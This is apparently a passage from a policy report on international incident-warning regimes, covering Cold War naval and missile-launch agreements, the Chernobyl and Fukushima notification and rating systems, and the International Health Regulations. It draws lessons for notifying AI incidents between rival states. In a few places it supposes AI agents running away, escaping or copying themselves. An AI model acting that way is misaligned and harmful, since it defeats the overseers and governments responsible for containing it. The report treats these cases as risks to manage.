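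Détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations in the early 1970s, probably helped produce the agreement. The US National Defense University lists it as one of three motives, along with fear that an incident would escalate and the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance operations. The United States proposed talks in 1968, under President Lyndon Johnson, but the two governments reached agreement only under Richard Nixon. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Nixon's early moves on arms control had signalled to Moscow that he was serious about better relations. The drop from 100 incidents to 40 also came during détente, so that figure alone doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the rules rather than to friendlier politics.

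The 1973 Arab–Israeli war and the years after 1979 are better tests. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo partly credits the agreement for the lack of a serious incident. Harassment returned when détente collapsed, most visibly around the Harlan County, but the reviews continued, and the Soviet navy backed down after the 1983 protest. Détente therefore seems to explain some of the good behaviour of the 1970s, but not why the two navies could still settle their complaints in the 1980s.

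Edward Melanson, who served on the US delegation, thought the Soviet navy had its own reason to protect the agreement, because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow. In 1989 the American and Soviet militaries used the naval text as a model for an agreement that also covered forces on land. Washington and Beijing agreed only to maritime consultations, without the Soviet agreement's detailed rules. Melanson's explanation suggests assigning an AI channel to an office on each side that gains standing from the work, since that office will want to keep the channel going when relations sour.

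### The risk reduction centres

In 1983 Warner, by then a senator, and Senator Sam Nunn led a working group that proposed centres to watch around the clock for events that might cause a nuclear incident, manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. The governments agreed to something much narrower. According to CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, the American negotiators suggested several roles, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

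The 1987 agreement placed one centre in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry, linked by satellite fax. According to the US State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres have no crisis-management role, and the hotline remains reserved for heads of government. The protocols require both ends to use fax machines of the same make and model. Each side writes in its own language, and the receiver translates. Either government may also send messages that no treaty requires, as a gesture of goodwill.

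The 1988 missile launch agreement put the new link into regular use. Earlier agreements had covered only some launches. The 1971 agreement applied to missiles flying beyond national territory towards the other country, and notices under the 1972 agreement did not have to mention missiles. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, the 1988 agreement instead required notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. This trigger requires almost no judgment by the sender, unlike "a risk of nuclear war".

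A launch notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The negotiators protected secrets by allowing these details to be vague. For a submarine launch, the sender can name a sea or one quarter of an ocean. The sender also decides how large an impact area to declare. A notice remains valid for four days, and a government doesn't have to send another if it postpones the launch within that period or cancels it. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise design a form that lets the receiver recognise an event without learning how the model works.

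The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. By its tenth anniversary it had handled 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements. The two countries later exchanged more than 25,000 under New START, their 2010 treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons. The link to Moscow has also carried cyber notifications, and operators test it every two hours. The centre now serves over 50 other partners.

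These totals show how much routine traffic the centres handled, but not whether they prevented any crises. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept this, and concede that there is little public evidence that the centres caused the absence of accidental escalation. They argue that the routine is still valuable because people are already in place to receive, translate and pass on an urgent message. Their best example is from 11 September 2001, when the United States had raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks and the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow about the higher alert and to add, "This is not directed at Russia", though no launch agreement required that message. An AI channel that carried only rare emergency notices would lack this routine, which is a reason to give it regular traffic,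 such as tests or notices of planned exercises.

The exchanges continued through the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The two countries sent each other 2,073 New START notifications in 2022, up from 1,704 in 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and demanded that Washington stop supporting Ukraine's defence. The United States voluntarily kept sending notifications until June, hoping to bring Russia back. Both governments said they would still use the centres for missile launch notices, and in October 2023 Gottemoeller and Zhukov reported that operators were still exchanging test and maintenance messages.

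New START has since expired, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes. The launch agreement is separate from that treaty and has no end date, and a government that wants to leave must give 12 months' written notice. Russia could use the treaty notifications as leverage in the dispute over Ukraine because they were part of a larger bargain about weapons. Launch notices are not part of that bargain, and they also help the sender, who doesn't want the other side to mistake a test for an attack. This is a further argument for keeping AI incident notices separate from disputes over chips.

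### The Norwegian rocket

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket. They had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance through an established procedure. For reasons that remain unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry, so the crews of Russia's early warning system were not expecting a rocket. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and that he and his top commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". They describe the incident as perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls the world has seen.

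The Norwegians knew about the launch, recognised that it called for a notice and sent one to the agreed address. The failure came inside the Russian government, where the notice never reached the radar crews. The last step in the chain therefore requires both a competent reader and a quick, reliable route from the office that receives a message to the people watching the screens.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if Norway had sent it through the Russian risk reduction centre. That is plausible, since the centre was part of the defence ministry. But the centre would still have had to pass the message to the warning crews, and without knowing why the original notice got lost, nobody can be sure it would have reached them.

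The 1988 agreement would not have required notice of the Norwegian launch, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not a strategic ballistic missile. The negotiators had tied the notice requirement to what was being launched, but a radar crew has to react to what it can see. A harmless AI event, such as an authorised security test that spills into a foreign network, could cause the same confusion. An AI agreement that covered only genuine accidents would exclude such events, even though the officials defending the foreign network might need a warning just as badly.

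## Reactor accidents and the 1986 notification convention

Norway's rocket notice got lost within the Russian government. Nine years earlier, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine, the Soviet government sent no notice, and other governments learned of the accident from their own radiation detectors. Six months later, a treaty requiring states to warn each other of such accidents was in force. In 1990, experts added a public scale for rating the severity of accidents, so nuclear safety now has a shared definition of seriousness as well as a written duty to notify.

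### How Chernobyl became known

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. That day, a Soviet deputy energy minister described the explosion and the collapsed roof in an internal message (National Security Archive, *Urgent Report*, 1986), but nobody told neighbouring countries.

At 7:30 on Monday morning, detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden picked up radiation on an employee's shoes. The managers suspected a leak at the plant and sent about 800 people away, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. But they found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings, and similar readings soon came in from a research centre 200 km down the coast, and from Finland and Denmark.

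Sweden's defence research institute had a network of air samplers to check compliance with nuclear test bans. The institute heard about the Forsmark alarm at 12:15 and analysed a sample just taken in Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the air had passed over the western Soviet Union. By about 13:00 the institute had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives this chronology and also records that radiation had begun to rise at some permanent Swedish stations on Sunday. Staff began collecting those stations' data systematically only on Monday, after the Forsmark alarm.

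The Soviet leadership met the same day. By then officials had evacuated some 40,000 of the 45,000 people in the city beside the plant, and one member reported that the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius on Sunday. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a quick announcement and nobody objected. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), a translation of the working record, contains no mention of Sweden, so it is unclear how far Swedish enquiries forced the decision. However, Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently ambassador to Washington, did remark that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway.

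Moscow's 44-word statement came after Sweden had spent a day demanding information, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. Moscow admitted that an accident had damaged a reactor and said that the victims were receiving aid, but it did not give the time of the accident or mention radiation. Foreigners had to guess at the rest, and one Western diplomat told UPI (1986) that the wording "almost certainly indicated that the death toll was high".

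### Five months to a treaty

In May 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, decided to have a notification agreement drafted. Experts from 62 countries drafted it in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. The circular *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that the IAEA's members adopted the text on 26 September and that it entered into force on 27 October. Entry into force required the consent of only three states.

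At the final drafting session, the American expert recalled that the United States had made a proposal in 1981 and the IAEA had already issued guidelines on the subject, but governments had not been ready to adopt a convention. The minutes appear in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Chernobyl made governments willing to act, and the earlier work helped the experts draft the convention quickly. That is a reason to draft AI notification rules even while neither government is ready to sign them.

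Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border, or could, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article covers reactors "wherever located", fuel and waste plants, transport, radioisotopes and power sources in space. It also makes each state responsible for notifying others about accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because companies run most of the systems that might fail.

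Article 2 divides the notice into two stages. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected that an accident has happened, with its nature, time and location. It must then "promptly" send the details in Article 5, which include:

- the facility and the assumed or established cause
- the type and quantity of the material released
- weather forecasts and radiation measurements
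- protective measures taken or planned, and how the release is likely to develop.

The state has to provide only the data it has at the time, so it can't use an unfinished investigation as an excuse for delaying the first warning. It must then send updates at suitable intervals, and it may give information in confidence.

Under Article 4, the IAEA forwards the first notice to other governments and international organisations, and supplies the details on request. The article does not give the IAEA power to investigate an accident or declare that one has occurred. Article 7 requires every party to name a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list.

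Article 6 requires a state that has provided information about an accident to answer an affected country's questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. A state that denies having had an accident therefore does not have to answer under Article 6. Its neighbours could still start a dispute under Article 11, which provides for arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any party may opt out of both when it joins.

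### Weapons accidents

Many of the experts wanted the convention to cover every nuclear accident, including those involving weapons. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose including any weapons activities, on national security grounds. The Indian expert answered the claim that weapons accidents were most unlikely by pointing out that the nuclear powers would then have almost nothing to report.

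The negotiators settled on Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would give such notice voluntarily. The French expert would have preferred the convention to cover all accidents, but also thought that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that endangered their security.

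Article 3 made notification of weapons accidents voluntary, which made the convention acceptable to governments that would have refused a duty to report them. The United States and China could do the same for military AI accidents. This would be a serious weakness, though, because military accidents are the ones a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack.

### What the threshold leaves open

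The convention does not define "radiological safety significance". The Dutch expert noted that the state where the accident happens decides, at least at first, what counts as significant and how likely the accident is to affect another country. Governments could disagree in good faith. The Swiss expert pointed out that European countries had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl.

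Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed also requiring a state to notify others of a release that had led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. At Chernobyl, Soviet officials could at first have argued that the cloud was unlikely to do harm abroad, but they could hardly have denied evacuating a city. The other experts did not accept the proposal, although the Dutch expert said he understood the final text to imply something similar.

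The rejected trigger is a useful model for AI. Under a similar rule, a government would notify others whenever it ordered an emergency shutdown. Officials would report something they had just done, instead of having to predict whether a runaway agent might do serious harm in foreign networks they cannot see. The rule would miss incidents that the government had failed to notice, but it would leave less room for wishful thinking about the others.

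### A shared scale of severity

Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. The scale has numerical criteria, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the previous one. The criteria and most of the examples below come from the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.

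| Level | Name | Release to the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | No release criterion | A member of the public receives more than the legal annual dose |
| 2 | Incident | No release criterion | A hospital's radiotherapy beam hits an electrician above the ceiling |
| 3 | Serious incident | No release criterion | A worker suffers severe radiation burns to one hand |
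| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | One person dies from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500 to 5,000 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000 to 50,000 | A waste tank explodes and releases 1,000 terabecquerels of strontium-90 |
| 7 | Major accident | More than about 50,000 | Chernobyl, 1986 |

Officials judge an event by its effects on people and the environment, by damage to the barriers inside a plant, and by how far the safety measures failed. The event is rated at the highest of the three levels. The third test covers near misses, which can reach Level 3 even if nobody is hurt. To rate a release of radioactive material, officials convert each substance into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. The strontium in the table has a factor of 20, so it counts as 20,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131.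 A severity scale for AI incidents would need some substitute for this common unit.

The scale is a tool for communicating with the public, according to the IAEA, and does not determine when the convention applies. Participation is voluntary, but the agency encourages countries to post events of Level 2 or above, and any others that attract international interest, within 24 hours if possible. The scale excludes military activities and malicious acts. An AI scale that excluded malicious acts would be awkward to use in the first hours of an incident, when officials may not know whether it was an accident or an attack.

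### The ratings of Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A week later the Japanese regulator, NISA, provisionally rated the damage at INES Level 5 and the loss of coolant in unit 4's fuel pool at Level 3 (Dalton, *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, 2011). Units 1, 2 and 3 each had a separate Level 5 rating. On 12 April NISA combined these into one event and raised the rating to Level 7 (NucNet, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, 2011).

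The change was based on a new estimate of the release, set out in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) from Japan's industry ministry, METI. NISA put the release at 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. INES counts each terabecquerel of caesium-137 as 40 of iodine-131, so the caesium added the equivalent of 244,000. The total was about 370,000, more than seven times the boundary for Level 7.

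Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from radiation measurements and estimated the Fukushima release at 630,000 terabecquerels. This was 70% higher than the other estimate but gave the same rating, which is an advantage of such wide bands. But the top band has no upper limit, so Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated Level 7, even though METI's figure for Chernobyl, 5.2 million terabecquerels, was 8 to 14 times the Fukushima estimates.

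Critics complain that ratings arrive late. Merrifield (2011), in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*, noted that the Level 7 rating came a month after the accident began and made people abroad more worried that things might get worse. Many people took the new rating as news of a fresh danger, but it reflected a better estimate of how much radioactive material had already escaped. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ, 2011) explained in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* that nothing at the plant had changed at the time and that radiation nearby was gradually falling.

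To allow for this problem, the manual calls for provisional ratings and later corrections. This is reasonable because nobody can measure a release from a wrecked reactor on the first day. But a foreign government that relied on the rating in late March would have badly underestimated the accident.

Another criticism is that states rate their own accidents. NISA was part of the Japanese government, and on 12 April the IAEA (2011) confirmed only that NISA had submitted a provisional Level 7 rating. Fukushima is weak evidence of deliberate bias, because Japan raised its own rating to the maximum and published its reasoning. A less candid government could have kept Level 5 for longer, and nobody else can overrule a government's rating under the scale.

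For radioactive material in transit, the manual suggests that the country where the consequences occur is usually best placed to submit the rating. The same approach would suit AI incidents that cross borders. If an AI agent from one country causes a power grid to fail in another, the country with the failed grid knows more about the damage.

### The ruthenium cloud

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. The amounts were harmless, and no government had announced an accident. The French nuclear safety institute placed the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service confirmed raised levels but said they were 100 to 10,000 times below the permitted maximum, according to Chemistry World's *Ruthenium-106 is thought to have escaped from a nuclear reprocessing facility*.

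Masson and colleagues then assembled a much larger body of evidence in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019). They analysed more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, in Europe and beyond (World Nuclear News, *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*). The ruthenium likely came from an accident during the reprocessing of spent fuel at Mayak, a Russian plant that had been making a radioactive source for a physics experiment (Physics Today, *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, 2019). In 2020 another team found that the mix of ruthenium isotopes was consistent with fuel from VVERs, a type of pressurised water reactor (ChemistryViews).

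Mayak and Russian officials denied responsibility. In December 2017, Russian officials suggested that the cloud might have come from a satellite that burned up in the atmosphere, according to Inverse's *Radioactive cloud over Europe finally traced to source*. Swedish pilots had checked for a satellite source in 1986 by sampling the air at different heights. No state has acknowledged causing the 2017 release.

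Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the convention. The material crossed borders, but Russia could argue that such low levels had no "radiological safety significance" for any other country. Notice would then have been optional under Article 3, and Article 6 would not have required Russia to answer questions. The event scale, by contrast, can rate an accident by the amount released, regardless of how little arrives abroad. Ruthenium-106 has a conversion factor of six, so a release of more than about 83 terabecquerels would reach Level 5. The duty to notify could therefore exclude an accident with the same rating as Three Mile Island.

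In both cases, other countries learned through independent detection that something had happened, what had escaped and roughly where it came from. In 1986 this also let Sweden begin protecting its food supply without waiting for Moscow, by keeping cows off contaminated grass. The convention's drafters had dropped an article that would have required affected states to send their readings to the IAEA, but in 2017 scientists pooled theirs anyway.

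Measurements taken abroad after the 2017 ruthenium release could not establish exactly what had gone wrong, and they were not enough to get anyone to admit to it. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government would have found it hard to stay silent, because it had a burning reactor and tens of thousands of evacuees to explain. Whoever released the ruthenium faced far less pressure, because the cloud had passed and nobody abroad was hurt.

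## Disease outbreaks and the International Health Regulations

A late warning can do far more damage in an outbreak of infectious disease than in a radioactive release, because an outbreak can grow as it spreads, while a radioactive cloud thins out. The main rules on such warnings are the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country and also cover chemical and radioactive releases. Officials answer a short set of questions to decide whether an event must be reported. Researchers have tested whether officials in different countries give the same answers.

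### From a list to a questionnaire

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted the first version of the International Health Regulations in 1951 and gave them their present name in 1969. By 2002 the regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Late that year SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China. Because it wasn't on the list, the regulations didn't require China to report it. The rest of the world recognised the outbreak weeks late, although some people already knew of its effects in China, according to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*.

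Health officials had known for years that the 1969 rules were inadequate and had spent a decade redrafting them. SARS prompted governments to finish the revision, as the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) recounts. They agreed on the new text in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's guide *International Health Regulations* describes the main change as a shift from a fixed list of diseases to an assessment of each event's risk to public health. A list can include only known dangers, which would also be a weakness of any list of AI incidents.

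### How a notice reaches the WHO

Each state must designate a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at all times. The focal point sends the notices, although other officials may judge the risk. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and, if it meets the criteria, another 24 hours to notify the WHO. Where possible, the notice should include case definitions, laboratory results, and the source and type of risk.

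The 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO starts when a state finishes its assessment, so the state can meet it even if the disease has been spreading for weeks. Officials who lack the information to complete an assessment can instead consult the WHO in confidence, according to a brief published by the Norwegian government. This lets a cautious government start talking before it concedes that the event is notifiable.

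Articles 9 and 10 of the regulations let the WHO use news articles, messages from doctors and other unofficial reports without waiting for a government to notify it. It must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request. If the state refuses to cooperate and the risk is great enough, the WHO may tell other governments what it knows. A government deciding whether to hide an outbreak must therefore consider that the WHO may hear of it anyway. The 1986 nuclear convention has no equivalent procedure.

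Declaring an emergency is a separate step from giving notice. The WHO's director-general first convenes a committee of experts, and the affected state may present its views to them. The director-general then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which until 2025 was the highest alert in the regulations.

### Four questions and two yeses

The rules for deciding what to notify are in Annex 2 of the regulations, known as the decision instrument. An official first checks whether the event involves smallpox, wild polio, a new subtype of human influenza or SARS. A single case of any of these requires notice. Some other diseases that can spread quickly between countries always require an assessment, but not always a notice. For these and for every other event, the official answers four questions:

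1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

An official who answers yes to at least two of the questions must notify the WHO. With fewer, the official does not notify the WHO yet but must reassess the event when more information arrives, according to the flow chart published by Bahrain's Ministry of Health.

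Annex 2 includes more specific questions under each main question to guide the answer. For the fourth, officials consider whether similar events have led to restrictions before, whether the source may be an exported product, whether the event is linked to an international gathering or a busy tourist area, and whether foreign officials or international media have asked about it. A yes to any of these counts as a yes to the fourth question, so an enquiry from a foreign journalist can supply one of the two yes answers that make an event notifiable.

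The Wuhan outbreak of December 2019 is a useful test case. Most of the evidence in the table comes from the panel's main report, *COVID-19* (2021).

| Question | Evidence at the end of December 2019 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin | Probably yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Gene sequencing had found signs of a new SARS-like coronavirus | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Signs that people were infecting each other, but no proof | Debatable |
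| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS, a similar event, had led to travel restrictions | Yes |

On this reading, the answer to two of the questions was already clearly yes. Nobody needed to establish whether people were infecting each other, which scientists spent the next three weeks investigating. The list of diseases that always require notification would not have covered the new virus, which resembled the SARS virus but was not the same one.

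### Ten scenarios and 142 focal points

A shared questionnaire is useful only if officials in different countries answer it similarly. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested this by sending ten invented scenarios to the focal points of 193 states. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 of them replied. For each scenario, they gave their personal opinion, judged each of the four criteria, and decided whether the regulations required notification. Seven international experts also judged the criteria and decided whether notification was required. The researchers treated an answer as the standard if at least five of the seven experts gave it.

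On six scenarios, between 76% and 91% of the focal points agreed that the WHO should be notified. On the other four, only 54% to 60% chose the most common answer. The experts found five events notifiable and four not, and could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The typical focal point recognised four of the five notifiable events, but would also have notified the WHO of about half of the events the experts found not notifiable.

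Those percentages make agreement between two particular governments look more likely than it is. If 80% of governments would notify the WHO of an event and 20% would not, two governments picked at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With a 55–45 split, they will agree about half the time. Rival governments may agree less often than a random pair, since each has reasons to interpret an unclear rule in its own favour.

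Agreement was high when common sense was enough to settle the matter. Few focal points doubted that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious, or that accidental blast and burn injuries would not spread abroad. They disagreed for several different reasons:

- *No number.* One scenario described a moderate rise in cases of dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes. Annex 2 does not specify how large a rise must be to count as serious.
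- *Unclear scope.* Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, and the text does not make clear how to treat animal diseases.
- *Two meanings of one word.* In another scenario, bacteria resistant to every available antibiotic appeared in one place. Growing resistance is expected in general, but this case was still unusual, and the decision to notify turned on which sense an official had in mind.
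- *Prediction.* Some officials may have judged the risk of spread by the nature of the disease, and others by whether it was about to cross a border. Whether other countries will restrict trade depends partly on politics.

Focal points disagreed most about the risk of international spread, which accounted for five of the ten judgements on which fewer than 60% of them agreed. One of those five concerned a SARS-like pneumonia that was killing health workers, but most focal points still wanted to notify the WHO because the outbreak was plainly both serious and unusual. Since an event has to meet only two of the four criteria, officials can disagree about one and still reach the same decision. In the dengue case, however, they disagreed about both seriousness and spread, and were almost evenly divided on whether to notify.

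About 64% of focal points also broke the two-yes rule at least once, usually by deciding not to notify after finding two criteria met. If all of them had followed the rule strictly, they would have chosen to notify the WHO of more events that the experts thought unimportant. The officials seem to have used their judgement to correct for criteria that were too broad. That is sensible in a health ministry, but in an agreement between rivals, one side could see the other's use of judgement as an excuse not to report.

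The survey measured what officials thought they should do, and some may have favoured notification because it looked more responsible. A WHO audit around the same time found that focal points "are not yet a major source of early information". Haustein and colleagues therefore suspected barriers within countries, such as weak surveillance, slow communication and political or economic worries. The officials could recognise a notifiable event well enough on paper, so the failures probably occurred before the information reached them or after they had decided.

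### The cost of false alarms

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) was a larger study of 175 real disease events. An investigator applied Annex 2 to each event using only what was known at the time. Three experts who did not know the investigator's decisions then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

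The investigator would have notified the WHO of 124 events, including 44 of the 46 that turned out to matter and 80 false alarms. The investigator's answers matched the experts' verdicts only half the time on seriousness and 58% of the time on unusualness. They matched 81% of the time on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions, perhaps because restrictions are rare and "no" is usually right. The result for spread is compatible with the survey, in which spread was the most disputed criterion, because the survey measured whether officials agreed with each other, while this study measured whether one person's answers matched what later happened.

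Edelstein and colleagues consider nearly two false alarms for each real one acceptable because Annex 2 misses so few real events, at least while the WHO receives few notices. The WHO is also not a rival of the governments that notify it. A government that received this many false alarms about AI from a competitor might start to ignore them, or wonder whether the competitor was trying to waste its time. An AI agreement may therefore need tighter criteria than Annex 2, even though they would miss more real incidents.

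### How long warnings take

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan et al., 2010) examined the WHO's public reports of outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. The median outbreak was discovered 23 days after it began, and the public heard of it after 32 days. Discovery became about 7% faster each year and public communication about 6% faster. But a follow-up study of 347 outbreaks, *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru et al., 2016), still found medians of 20 and 32 days. The 24 hours allowed for notification add little to delays of this length.

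It is hard to tell how much the 2005 regulations helped. Kluberg and colleagues found that countries discovered outbreaks faster after the regulations took effect in June 2007, but did not announce them significantly faster. The gain in discovery was larger when the researchers used June 2005, two years before the regulations took effect, as the dividing date. Better internet surveillance and the memory of SARS could explain much of the gain. The study measured only public announcements, so it can't show whether governments became quicker to tell the WHO in private.

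*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect and report an outbreak from its willingness to tell other countries. Many states lacked that capacity. Fewer than 20% of WHO members had the surveillance and response systems that the regulations required by the June 2012 deadline, according to *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*.

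The follow-up study offers a hint about governments' willingness to report outbreaks. Kluberg and colleagues divided outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was, and saw no clear trend in the delay to discovery or the delay to communication. But the gap between the two median delays grows steadily from the most to the least democratic group. It is 6 days in the most democratic group (17 days to discovery, 23 to communication) and 22.5 days in the least democratic (10 and 32.5). The least democratic governments may therefore have found outbreaks quickly and then kept quiet for longer. This is only suggestive, because subtracting medians is a crude method and the groups also differed in their diseases and regions.

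Sharing information across a border can reveal an outbreak that neither country would have noticed alone. In April 2009, American and Mexican officials each had signs of what became the H1N1 influenza pandemic, but it was the end of the normal flu season and no single finding in either country was exceptional. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that the pandemic could have taken longer to detect without communication between countries. It also estimates that faster testing of samples from California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, though probably still too late to contain the virus, which Easter travellers had already spread.

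### Punishing the country that reports

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and export markets within days. The regulations therefore discourage travel and trade restrictions that go further than the risk warrants. But the WHO can only recommend restraint, and each government decides whether to close its border.

On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, to the WHO. Within days Britain, the European Union, the United States and other governments restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these governments were punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. The restrictions had limited effect on the virus because it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

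Governments that imposed the bans could argue that they had only hours to decide and that even a short delay in the disease's spread would give hospitals time to prepare. That may have been a reasonable defence for each of them, but a health minister watching the episode would still have learned that prompt notice can lead to costly bans.

The early months of COVID-19 are a less clear case of punishment. When the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, its expert committee recommended no travel restrictions. By 23 March, 174 countries, territories and areas had some in place, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. By then the virus had spread so widely that most of the restrictions were no longer aimed at the country that first reported it. Scholars disagree about whether indiscriminate border closures broke the regulations or were a necessary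 defence.

The fourth question in Annex 2 makes the problem worse. A risk of travel or trade restrictions counts towards the duty to notify, so a state may have to notify partly because it expects other countries to impose them. The question has a good purpose, since an early official account can prevent an overreaction to rumours. But a government that doubts other countries will show restraint has a reason to answer no. An AI agreement could create a similar conflict if reporting that a model had escaped led another party to ban the developer's products.

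### The first weeks of COVID-19

Doctors and laboratories in Wuhan acted quickly. By the end of December 2019, they had noticed unusual clusters of pneumonia, sent samples for sequencing and alerted the local health authorities. The authorities sent two urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December, and a Chinese business publication reported one of them the next morning.

The WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the media reports and emailed the WHO for more information. A translation of the Chinese article appeared on ProMED, a website that tracks disease reports, and the WHO's monitoring system picked it up. The WHO's office in China also noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan health commission. None of these was a notification from China's national government.

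The WHO asked China for more information on 1 January 2020 and formally requested verification on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases the same day. The WHO's right to use unofficial reports had worked as its drafters intended. On 5 January, six days after the first notices to Wuhan's hospitals, the WHO alerted all governments.

The WHO and its members then spent weeks establishing how dangerous the disease was. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January that it was spreading from person to person. Members of the WHO's committee disagreed on 22 and 23 January about whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January.

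The panel blamed the rules more than any one official. It considered the formal procedures "much too slow" and some of the duties to share information too vague. It credited the WHO with spreading the first alert quickly, but thought the WHO should also have told governments to assume people were infecting each other until the evidence showed otherwise. Under that approach, uncertainty about a dangerous event is a reason to issue a stronger warning. A government that suspects an AI agent is copying itself could likewise advise others to block it before investigators have confirmed what it is doing.

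Faster notice would have solved only part of the problem. Most governments did little for weeks after the declaration, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It said that governments did not fully understand the threat and that waiting seemed less costly than acting. Every government had received the warning, but many did not understand that an international emergency was the highest alert the WHO could issue. Some acted only after 11 March, when the WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a term that does not appear in the 2005 regulations.

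### The 2025 amendments and the United States

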